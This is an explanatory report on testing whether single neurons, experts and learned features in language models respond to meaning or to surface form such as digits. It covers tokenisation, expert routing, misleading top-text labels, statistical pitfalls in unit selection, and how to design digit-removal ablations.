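# Does a neuron or expert respond to meaning or to surface form? Ablation tests on single units of language models

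## What does it mean to say that a neuron or an expert responds to something?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of similar layers. Training sets billions of numbers in these layers without anyone writing the rules by hand, so researchers try to work out afterwards what the parts do. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. One common method is to collect the texts on which a single component is most active and give the component a label such as "financial text".

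The label "responds to financial texts" is a claim about meaning, and it may be wrong. The component may instead be responding to digits, which are common in financial texts. An experiment can distinguish the two possibilities by removing the digits, keeping the content, and measuring how much of the activity remains.

In this report, we say that a component responds to something when the numbers it computes are higher on texts where that thing is present than on some other texts. Which numbers we compare, and at which point in the text, depends on the component.

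### From text to tokens

Before any layer runs, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks, digits or groups of digits. Most tokenisers are built by procedures that search for a compact way to encode a large body of text. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) point out in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that these procedures suit numerals badly, because a numeral's meaning depends on the place of each digit. Developers have therefore added special rules for numbers, which differ between models. PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give every digit its own token. Newer Llama models and the open-weight GPT models have a separate token for each number of one, two or three digits. The number 347, an example from *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), is a single token under a multi-digit scheme and three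 tokens in Gemma 2.

Tokenizers split longer numbers in ways that have little to do with their value. According to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1, that model groups digits in threes from the left, so 1250000 becomes 125, 000 and 0. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports experiments that used commas to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right, which splits the same number into 1, 250 and 000.

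This matters for any test that involves digits. If each word in the sentence "Revenue rose to 1250000 dollars" is one token, a Qwen model processes 11 tokens, of which 7 (64 per cent) are digits, while Llama 3.1 processes 7 tokens, of which 3 (43 per cent) consist of digits. A component that is active only on digits would have a clearly higher average over this sentence in the Qwen model than in Llama 3.1, although the text is the same.

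### How a token takes up its context

Each token enters the first layer as a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens up to that point and adds a weighted mixture of information from their vectors. The feed-forward part then applies the same transformation to each position separately.

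The feed-forward part at the token "7" reads only the vector at that position, but by then the vector can hold a good deal about the words before it, for instance that the 7 belongs to a price or that the document is an annual report. Such context enters as early as the first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the joint output of several first-layer attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, by a linear summary of the surrounding text. It uses that summary to identify hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to high-level properties of the context.

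If a researcher deletes the digits from a page, the neuron's or expert's activity can change at every later token, including words that the edit did not touch.

### Neurons

A neuron is one element inside the feed-forward part. It takes the token's vector x, multiplies it by a set of weights w, adds a constant b, and passes the result through a nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w · x + b)

The number a is the neuron's activation at that token. In the original transformer, σ replaces negative values with zero. Many recent models multiply two such terms, and their activations can be negative. The neuron then adds its fixed output vector, scaled by a, to the token's representation, so a large activation makes a large contribution only if the output vector is not tiny.

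A neuron computes an activation at every token, so a whole sentence or document has no single activation. Researchers summarise the activations, usually by taking their mean or maximum.

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) note in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that researchers also call neurons "features", "units" and "experts". Below, "expert" always means the much larger component described next, and "unit" means either a neuron or an expert.

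### Experts and the router

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward part with several parallel ones, called experts, each with its own neurons. Only a few experts run on each token, which limits computation as the model grows. A small network, the router, chooses which ones. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) describe the steps in *Mixture-of-Experts*. The router computes a raw score, the gate logit, for every expert. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a routing weight.

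Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2, and that the router produces these scores at some token:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Share over all four | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Routing weight after top-k selection | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The layer's output is 0.73 times the output of A plus 0.27 times the output of B. C and D do not run. In this version, the weights of the selected experts again sum to one. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, give the usual method, which sets every score outside the top k to minus infinity before the softmax. Other models keep the original shares, here 0.61 and 0.22. ElKady and colleagues describe both variants as common.

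Suppose the next token raises C's gate logit to 1.1 and leaves the other three unchanged. B's routing weight still drops from 0.27 to 0. Whether an expert runs depends on the other experts' logits as well as its own, whereas a neuron's activation in an ordinary feed-forward layer doesn't depend on the other neurons in that layer.

"The expert responds" can therefore refer to at least four measurements: the gate logit, the selection rate (the share of tokens on which the router selects the expert), the routing weight, or the size of what the expert adds to the token's vector. These can differ. For example, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) warn in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert's output may still be close to zero. For neurons inside an expert, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measure a neuron's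 contribution as the product of its activation, its expert's routing weight and the length of the neuron's output vector, so a very active neuron contributes little if its expert has a very low routing weight.

The name "expert" can also mislead, because designers don't assign experts to subjects such as code or finance. Any division of labour develops during training. The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer, so the same word can go to different experts in two sentences. Describing an expert as "for financial text" means at most that the router selects it for many of the tokens in such text.

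Besides neurons and experts, researchers test learned features. A learned feature is a direction in the model's activations found by a second trained model, usually a sparse autoencoder. This second model rebuilds the activations by combining a few directions from a large set (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). Like a neuron or an expert, a learned feature has a number at every token, which is how much of its direction the combination contains.

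### Surface and semantic selectivity

Selectivity is a difference in response between two sets of texts. If a neuron has a mean activation of 1.8 on financial reports and 0.3 on short stories, the difference is 1.5. Herbst and colleagues rank neurons by the absolute size of this difference. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, divide it by the standard deviation of the activations, which gives 3 if the standard deviation is 0.5. Others divide one mean by the other to get a contrast ratio, which is 6 in this example.

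Whichever formula is used, the result depends on the two sets of texts as well as the neuron. Financial reports differ from short stories in subject, use of digits, sentence length, share of capital letters and much else, and we cannot tell from the number 1.5 which of these differences produced it.

If a router often selects an expert on financial reports, the expert may have surface selectivity, meaning that its selection depends on a property of the written form, in this case digits. Or it may have semantic selectivity, meaning that its selection depends on what the text is about and would persist if someone changed the wording. Both explanations fit the reports that gave the expert its label, but they lead to different predictions for other texts.

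| Text | If the expert follows digits | If the expert follows finance |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report with its figures | high | high |
| The same report, with "a little over a million" in place of 1250000 | low | high |
| Bus timetable | high | low |
| Short story without numbers | low | low |

A search for "financial" experts usually compares only the top row with the bottom row, which cannot show whether an expert responds to meaning or to surface form. The two middle rows can separate these explanations, but some ambiguity remains because "a little over a million" is still a quantity. An expert that responds to any mention of an amount, in digits or in words, would look like a financial expert on the second row but might have nothing to do with finance.

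That intermediate case is typical. Surface and semantic selectivity are the ends of a range, and there are many stops on the way:

- token identity, where the unit is active at "7" wherever it stands;
- token in context, where it is active at "7" only inside a price or a date;
- word sense, where it is active at "bank" the lender and not at "bank" the riverside;
- topic, where it is active across a passage on company accounts, digits or no digits;
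- register, where it is active on the formal prose of company filings, whatever they report.

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists examples of what a model might represent, ranging from surface form to meaning. One is that a token ends the phrase "Eiffel Tower", and another is that a text is Python code. A third example, between these two, is that a number describes a group of people. Such a number looks like digits on the page but has a semantic role.

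People cannot easily place a unit on this range from examples alone. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, ten from each layer. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 text beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students described the patterns they found in these texts and classified them as shallow (recurring words, for example) or semantic (a recurring topic). Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common in higher layers. A neuron in the first layer was associated with texts ending in "substitutes", and one in the sixteenth with texts about television shows. A neuron in the sixth layer was associated with military texts ending in "base" or "bases", a pattern the annotators marked as both shallow and semantic.

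One of their semantic examples, a neuron in layer 13 labeled "ends with a time range", shows the difficulty. All three of the prefixes printed for it contain clock times in digits, followed by "am" or "pm". A neuron that responded to digits next to "am" or "pm" would have yielded the same three examples, so they don't establish that the label is right, though it may well be.

### Two meanings of "ablation"

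Ablation can mean removing words from the input or removing hidden units inside the network. An early paper, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), called both "erasure". The two experiments answer different questions, so they need separate names.

Input ablation changes the text and leaves the model intact. To find what drives a unit, the researcher removes a feature such as digits, keeps the rest of the content, and compares the unit's response before and after. The response ratio is the mean response after the removal divided by the mean response before it. Geva and colleagues ran a rough version of this test on 1,600 neurons. They took the 50 texts that most activated each neuron, deleted the first, the last or a random token, and measured the change in activation. Deleting the last token had the largest effect. That effect was smaller in the upper layers,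 which fits the annotators' finding that these layers hold fewer shallow patterns. The test is weak evidence on whether neurons respond to meaning, because deleting a word removes both its form and its content.

Unit ablation changes the model and leaves the text intact. The researcher sets the unit's output to zero or another fixed value (Ait Hou and Hwa use its average over a dataset) and measures how the model's predictions change. A neuron's effect on the output can be very different from what activates it. Geva and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates strongly on texts that describe a period of time and end in "a", and whose output vector favours "while" as the next word. Input ablation could show whether the activation depends on the period of time or only on the "a", and unit ablation could show whether "while" becomes less likely without the neuron, but neither result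 would imply the other.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) makes the same separation for learned features. It scores each description on how accurately it identifies what triggers the feature and, separately, on how well it captures the feature's effect on the output. Separate scores are useful because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a feature can be described well in words even if the network doesn't use it.

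### Units that respond to several things

A unit often responds to more than one thing. Geva and colleagues' annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling a neuron polysemantic only if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and interventions on it change the model's behaviour with respect to both.

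The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that they can arise without superposition. If the features' directions do not line up with individual neurons, each neuron responds partly to several features, even when the layer has enough dimensions for all of them.

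A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity, so a test of one response may not justify a label for the whole neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on company accounts and also on chess notation. Removing the digits from company accounts tests only its response to company accounts. Even if that response is unchanged, its response to chess notation could depend entirely on digits. The label "semantic" would then describe only the first response. The same problem applies to experts, each of which contains many neurons. Zhou and colleagues conclude that experts serve several domains, but researchers still dispute whether routing follows the domain or the token.

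Calling a neuron "polysemantic" can confuse form with meaning. If a neuron is active both for "bank" in the sense of a lender and for "bank" in the sense of a riverside, the standard measures count two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the neuron may be responding only to the word "bank". They call such neurons sense-blind, and they call neurons sense-selective if their activation differs strongly between the two meanings. Listing more topics from the texts that activate a sense-blind neuron most would make it look more polysemantic, even though every text contains the same word.

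## How can the choice of texts and of units create a meaning that is not there?

Researchers usually label a unit using the ten or twenty passages on which it is most active. A person or a second language model names what these passages have in common.

Suppose a neuron responds only to digits, and 95 per cent of the most digit-heavy passages in the corpus are about company finances. If the neuron's top ten passages are effectively a random sample of these, all ten will be financial about 60 per cent of the time. A neuron that responds to company finances would produce much the same list, because its top passages would also be full of digits. A careful reader could label both neurons "financial text".

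The list of top passages rarely includes any that could distinguish the two neurons, such as a bus timetable or a financial report without its figures. Extending the list from ten passages to twenty mostly adds more balance sheets.

### One neuron with three meanings

The best-known demonstration that top texts can mislead comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model from 2018. The researchers used it to turn each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, taken from the final layer, and called each position in the vector a neuron. (These are not feed-forward neurons in the sense used above, but the method of labelling is the same.)

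The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed between datasets. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they reported historical events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists could have confidently labelled the neuron.

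Form and subject are also hard to separate within each list. The Quora questions printed in the paper all have doubled quotation marks around the song titles, and the Wikipedia sentences all start with digits.

To see how common the problem was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighting of all 768 numbers), or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. Almost any direction in this model therefore has top sentences with something in common, so finding a pattern is hardly evidence that a neuron encodes it. Across the four datasets, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

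Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the datasets occupy different regions of the model's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ from one dataset to the next. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together, so sentences at the same extreme tend to resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Third, people vary in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

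A few associations between tokens and neurons do hold generally. The researchers took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Between 23 and 30 per cent of token–neuron pairs showed such a trend within a single dataset, but only 1.9 per cent did across all four. One dataset therefore isn't enough to find out which associations are general.

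A more varied corpus would only partly solve this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect the neurons it studies, partly because their top texts come from at least two sections of the Pile, a large mixed collection. This gives some protection against the quirks of one source, but it does not separate digits from finance, because company filings and business news contain both.

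### How well do automatic labels predict new activations?

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. They scored each label by having GPT-4, using only the label, predict the neuron's activation at each token of ten texts, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored 0.8 or more.

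For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted its label. The researchers also searched a corpus for other strings that activated the neuron. Of all the test phrases on which a neuron was active, only half fitted its label. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, their combined measure of the two rates fell from 0.56 to zero, so the labels did contain information about the neurons. One neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active in a sentence with 1959 and in one about revamping a website, but inactive in a sentence with 2003.

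The original scores missed such errors because OpenAI used ten texts, of which five were top texts and five were random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5 per cent, so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score. The same holds for a digit neuron with the label "financial text", because five random texts will seldom include a bus timetable, where the label fails.

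A single feature can also have conflicting labels. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues neurons and learned features, gives a learned feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B two labels: "manor houses, Baylor College, Regina" and numeric tokens. It gives a feature in layer 31 of Gemma 3 12B four: "modes", numeric tokens, very large numbers, and calls to action and link text on web pages. The first label for each feature comes from a different labelling method than the rest, which may explain some of the conflict. The site shows no activating texts for either feature, so a visitor cannot check which label is right, if any is.

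*DECODE* (2026), a study of how automatic labelling fails, points out that learned features have no known correct description to compare a label with. Researchers can instead use the label to predict how the feature will respond to new texts, then check whether it does.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether a feature is active on texts that resemble its activating examples. For each feature, a language model read 15 examples, without seeing the feature's label, and wrote ten similar texts. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 per cent) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain this, because human judges called 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from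 its real examples, against 83 per cent for held-back real examples.

Most features with good labels passed, although the researchers had first set aside about four-fifths of the features they sampled because these were too rare or were inactive on shortened texts. Even a perfect result would not show whether a feature responds to meaning or to surface form, because a language model that imitates ten financial passages full of digits will write financial passages full of digits.

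*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) changed the form of sentences but kept their meaning. The study used 300 sentences and examined learned features in Gemma 3 27B. It selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content. The table gives the share of cases in which these features were inactive on another version of the same sentence.

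| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English rewording | 15% | 7% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 21% | 26% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21% | 35% |

The two Serbian versions use the same words in different scripts, so the gap at layer 53 cannot come from meaning. The labels did not indicate it. Still, the features were active on most of the new versions, which a response to particular English words could not explain. Some of the failures to activate probably occurred because Karne included features that were only just active on the original sentence and could easily become inactive when it was reworded.

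Finally, a high score may be weak evidence that a label is right. In "fuzzing", a common scoring method, a language model sees a label and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 such tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. In 91 per cent of the activating passages, the most active token was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The language models, which read the label, reached 0.838.

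Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code, partly by inference. But a rule that used only the number of marks, not their inferred positions, still reached 0.969. Chen found little sign that the language models had used these cues, though few test items could have revealed it. A score of 0.84 is weak evidence that the labels are right, since a method could do better without reading them, but the result does not show that the labels are wrong.

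Chen therefore recommends reporting scores beside those of rules that ignore the label, and checking how the scores change when the labels are shuffled among features. On passages cut at random points, which removes the middle-token cue, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations of 49 features. The correlation fell to 0.013 with shuffled labels, so the real labels were informative, though far from complete descriptions.

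### Scoring a digit label with a program

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs in each. To describe these neurons, they wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token yes or no. One test, contains_digit, checks whether a token contains a digit, which can be decided without a language model.

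They scored a test by how much of the variance in a neuron's activation disappears once the answer is known:

R = 1 − [(1 − β) · Var(v | y = 0) + β · Var(v | y = 1)] / Var(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and β is the share of tokens with the answer yes. R is 0 if the activation varies as much within the two groups as it does overall, and 1 if it is constant within each group.

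For example, take a corpus in which half the tokens belong to financial texts, a tenth of all tokens contain digits, and nine-tenths of those digit tokens are in the financial texts. One neuron has a mean activation of 2.0 at every kind of digit token and 0.1 elsewhere. Another has a mean of 2.0 only at digit tokens in financial texts and 0.1 elsewhere. Around these means, both vary with a variance of 0.25. The scores are then:

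| Test | Neuron active at all digits | Neuron active only at digits in financial texts |
|---|---|---|
| Token contains a digit | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Token is in a financial text | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.54 |

This rules out "financial text" as a description of the first neuron, because the score covers every token and most tokens in financial texts contain no digit. A list of top passages could not rule it out. But contains_digit also scores well for the second neuron, whose response to a digit depends entirely on the subject. A researcher who ran only the first two tests would conclude that both neurons simply respond to digits. The combined test shows the difference, but only by a margin of 0.06, which would be even smaller with fewer digits outside the financial texts.

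Gurnee and colleagues found that the most common kind of universal neuron was active at one word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. They also found many neurons that follow topics, but say these are much harder to test automatically. To test them, they had to rely on which section of the corpus a text came from and on topics they had labelled by hand, so they expect to have missed many. A search of this kind will find digit neurons more easily than finance neurons, so we can't use its results to judge which are more common in the model.

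The method would suit a neuron in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small that Neuronpedia labels "parts of text containing numbers and digits", with no score for the label.

### Ten thousand candidates

Researchers often choose a label first and then look for a unit that fits it. To find a "financial expert", for example, they measure how often each expert is selected on financial texts and on other texts, and keep the expert with the largest difference.

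A model with 40 mixture-of-experts layers of 256 experts each has 10,240 candidates. Suppose none of them has anything to do with finance, and the researcher accepts any expert whose difference has a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. About 10 experts will pass by chance. If the researcher then reads their top texts to confirm the result, the BERT experiment suggests that many will show a pattern.

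*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper reproduces this error with an untrained BERT model with random weights. Over 300 film-review sentences, several components of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction.

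A correction removes those correlations, but the paper warns of harder cases, in which an effect is too large to be due to chance yet no larger than in a network with random weights. Such a network still turns different words into different vectors, so some differences between two sets of texts will appear in its activations even though it has learned nothing.

### Why the winner shrinks

Even when some experts really do respond to finance, the top-ranked one will usually seem to respond more strongly than it does. Its measured difference is its true difference plus an error that depends on which texts were in the sample. Choosing the largest measured difference favours experts with a large error that increases it, and that error will not carry over to new texts.

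If all 10,240 true differences are zero and each measurement has a standard error of one percentage point, the winner will be ahead by almost four points on average (assuming independent, normally distributed errors). On new texts, its expected difference is zero. If instead the true differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point, the same as the error, the winner will measure about 5.4 points and can be expected to keep half of that, 2.7 points. In general, the share it keeps is

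(variance of the true differences) / (variance of the true differences + variance of the error)

Researchers can measure this ratio by repeating the experiment. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) did so in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* for the scores of automatic labels. These scores differ from a unit's responses, but researchers also use them to pick out units. The team scored about 250 learned features in each of two models several times, changing only the random draw of texts. For the prediction score that OpenAI introduced, the estimated ratio was around zero in both models. For a score based on telling activating from non-activating texts, it was 0.18 and 0.07.

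For both kinds of score, the ten best features on one draw of texts overlapped with the ten best on another no more than expected by chance, which with 250 features is less than one feature. The mean score over all features was fairly stable, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed this. Rewording the labels left most rankings largely intact, which suggests that the choice of texts was the main reason the rankings changed.

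### Circular tests and how to repair them

A test is circular if the texts used to select a unit also serve as evidence for it. Say a researcher picks the expert whose response differs most between 50 financial texts and 50 others, then uses the same texts to report that this expert "significantly prefers" the financial ones. The procedure would have produced this result even if no expert responded to finance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how brain researchers made the same mistake and obtained spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

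Circular selection can also distort an input ablation. Suppose a neuron is selected partly because a few of the 50 financial texts contain words that happen to activate it. When the researcher rewrites those texts without digits, the rewrite may also remove some of those words. The neuron's response would then fall, and the researcher would attribute the drop to the missing digits.

The most direct fix is to choose the expert on one set of texts and test only that expert on held-out texts. This involves a single comparison, so the usual threshold of 0.05 is fair. If the researcher tests ten experts, the threshold for each should be 0.005. The held-out texts should also come from a different source. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had split the Quora questions into random halves, neuron 221 would probably have appeared to respond to song titles in both.

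If there are too few texts to hold some back for testing, a researcher can correct for the number of units searched. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the significance threshold by the number of candidates. With 10,240 candidates, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.000005, and real but moderate effects will often fail to meet it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows a small share of false positives among the units it accepts. If 40 of the 10,240 experts have p-values below 0.0002, about two of them would be expected by chance, so a researcher who can tolerate 5 per cent false positives may keep all 40. Neither correction removes the overestimate of the top unit's effect, so new texts are still needed to measure it.

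Shuffling gives a similar safeguard with fewer assumptions. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "financial" and "other" to the texts, recomputes the difference for all 10,240 experts, and records the largest. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the largest difference can be by chance. The largest difference under the real labels should exceed at least 95 per cent of the recorded values. Because each repetition repeats the whole search, the comparison accounts for the number of experts and for the competition between experts in a layer for the same tokens. The researcher should shuffle the labels of whole documents, not of single tokens, since a thousand tokens from one annual report are not a thousand independent observations.

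An expert that responds to digits will pass all of these checks. Held-out texts, corrections and shuffling protect against differences that arise by chance, but the router selects this expert more often on financial texts because they contain more digits, and it will do so again on new financial texts. To find out whether the digits or the subject causes the difference, the researcher needs an input ablation.

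## How is a surface feature removed while the content stays fixed?

Ideally, the original and edited texts in an input ablation form a counterfactual minimal pair, differing only in the removed feature and whatever necessarily changes with it. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) could build such pairs in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* because they used computer-drawn images. They sampled 1,000 sets of background settings, such as the positions and sizes of the shapes, and drew each set once for every combination of shape, outline and layout. Two images could therefore differ only in shape.

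Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that every edit to a text is a "compound treatment", because it changes both the property under study and the words that express it. Removing the digits from a sentence may also change its length, its fluency and the information it gives about amounts. A digit ablation therefore needs further comparisons to separate the effect of the digits on a unit's response from the effects of these other changes.

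### Rival explanations and suitable texts

Suppose a router often selects one expert on financial texts, including held-out ones. Before editing the texts, the researcher should write down the possible explanations and what each one predicts. The router may select the expert for digits, for amounts in any form, for the subject of company finances, or only when digits and finance appear together. If the researcher writes the predictions after seeing the results, almost any pattern will seem to fit one of them.

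The test texts should contain digits that an editor can remove without losing the meaning. Some digits are part of a name, as in "10-K", the form on which American companies file their annual reports. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) points out that a model has to treat the same digit tokens, such as 911, sometimes as a number and sometimes as a string of characters. Rewriting "10-K" as "ten-K" produces a term that hardly anyone uses, and there is no quantity for the rewrite to preserve. It is safer to leave such texts out or analyse them separately.

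### Four edits to one sentence

The table shows four ways to remove the digits from the invented sentence "Revenue from 340 stores rose last year". The token counts assume that each word or symbol is one token, and that 340 is one token in Llama 3 and three in a Qwen model.

| Edit | Result | Tokens in Llama 3 | Tokens in Qwen | Quantity that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Revenue from 340 stores rose last year | 7 | 9 | exact |
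| Spell out | Revenue from three hundred forty stores rose last year | 9 | 9 | exact |
| Use a vague word | Revenue from several stores rose last year | 7 | 7 | vague, and probably smaller |
| Use a neutral symbol | Revenue from # stores rose last year | 7 | 7 | a hint that a number belongs there |
| Delete | Revenue from stores rose last year | 6 | 6 | none, apart from the plural |

Spelling out a number preserves the quantity for a human reader, but seems to preserve it only partly for a model. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) trained probes, which are small models that read information from a larger model's internal vectors, to recover numbers from Llama 3 8B. The training examples were all written in digits. The probes' accuracy on the words "zero" to "fifty", which they had not seen in training, varied by layer and peaked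 at 68.6 per cent at layer 14. A unit that responds to amounts might therefore respond less to a spelled-out number simply because the model represents the amount less clearly at that layer.

Changing the notation can also change a model's answers. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, found that arithmetic accuracy drops substantially when the same problem is written in less common scripts or number formats. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), models asked to pick the larger of two numbers in different notations were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. So a weaker response to "three hundred forty" than to "340" does not prove that a unit needs digits.

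The word "several" reads naturally and leaves the Llama 3 token count unchanged. But it makes the company sound much smaller, so a drop in the response could come from the missing digits or the smaller size. "Several hundred" is closer in meaning but uses one more token.

Replacing a number with a neutral symbol removes its value but keeps its place in the text. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) uses placeholders to distinguish a prompt's content from its format in models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers replaced details with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" and kept the layout of each trial. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means no better than chance. The average over 27 experiments was 0.84 without the task instructions, −0.12 when placeholders also replaced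 the details, and −0.26 when only the history of choices remained. Most of the loss came from removing the details, and much less from removing the layout.

A symbol such as "#" is rare in the middle of a sentence from an annual report, so a unit may respond to its oddity. Repeating the test with a different symbol helps to check for this. For a Qwen model, the researcher might write "###" to keep three tokens, but should check the token count, since the tokeniser may merge the characters into one token.

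Deleting the number removes both the digits and the quantity they express. Deletion works well here because 340 only modifies "stores". In "Revenue rose to 340 million dollars", deleting the digits would leave "rose to million dollars", so an editor would have to cut the whole phrase, including "dollars", which is itself a financial word. Deletion also moves every later word forward. Replacing 340 with "the" avoids this shift in Llama 3, where the sentence keeps its seven tokens, but not in Qwen.

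No single edit separates the written form of a number from its meaning, but spelling out and deletion do so in combination:

| If the unit follows | "340 stores" | "three hundred forty stores" | "stores" |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits | high | low | low |
| amounts in any form | high | high | low |
| company finances | high | high | high |

A unit might also respond weakly to the spelled-out sentence and strongly to the one with no number, which none of the three explanations predicts. The likely cause would be a side effect of spelling out the number, such as the extra length or the unusual wording.

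### Checking the edit

When there are hundreds of texts to edit, a language model usually does the editing, and it may "improve" other parts of the text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure to prevent this. The editor must leave everything else as it is, even awkward phrasing, and may declare an edit infeasible. A second model then judges the rewrite, seeing only the original, the new version and the intended change. Automatic checks then confirm, for example, that the text changed and that its word count is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. The procedure discards any rewrite that fails.

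That study edited words that reveal a person's gender, but the same approach suits digits. A program can confirm that no digits remain and that company names and financial terms are still there. The allowed range of word counts would have to be much narrower, because a text that is 30 per cent longer than the original is a poor match for a test on single units.

Human judges or another model should check whether the content survived, without knowing which unit is being tested or how it responded. They can read only the edited text and answer questions about it, such as what its topic is and whether it says revenue rose. If their answers match those of judges who read the original, the edit has preserved the content those questions cover.

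Judges can also look for other surface features that the edit left behind. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a judge examine ten texts on which a learned feature is strongly active, with the feature's number and activation values hidden. The feature counts as semantic only if one concept fits at least six of the texts and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a type of punctuation, explains them. The same check is useful after a digit ablation. If every edited financial text still contains a dollar sign or the word "revenue", a unit that responds to either will still respond, and the researcher has ruled out digits but has not shown that the unit responds to the subject.

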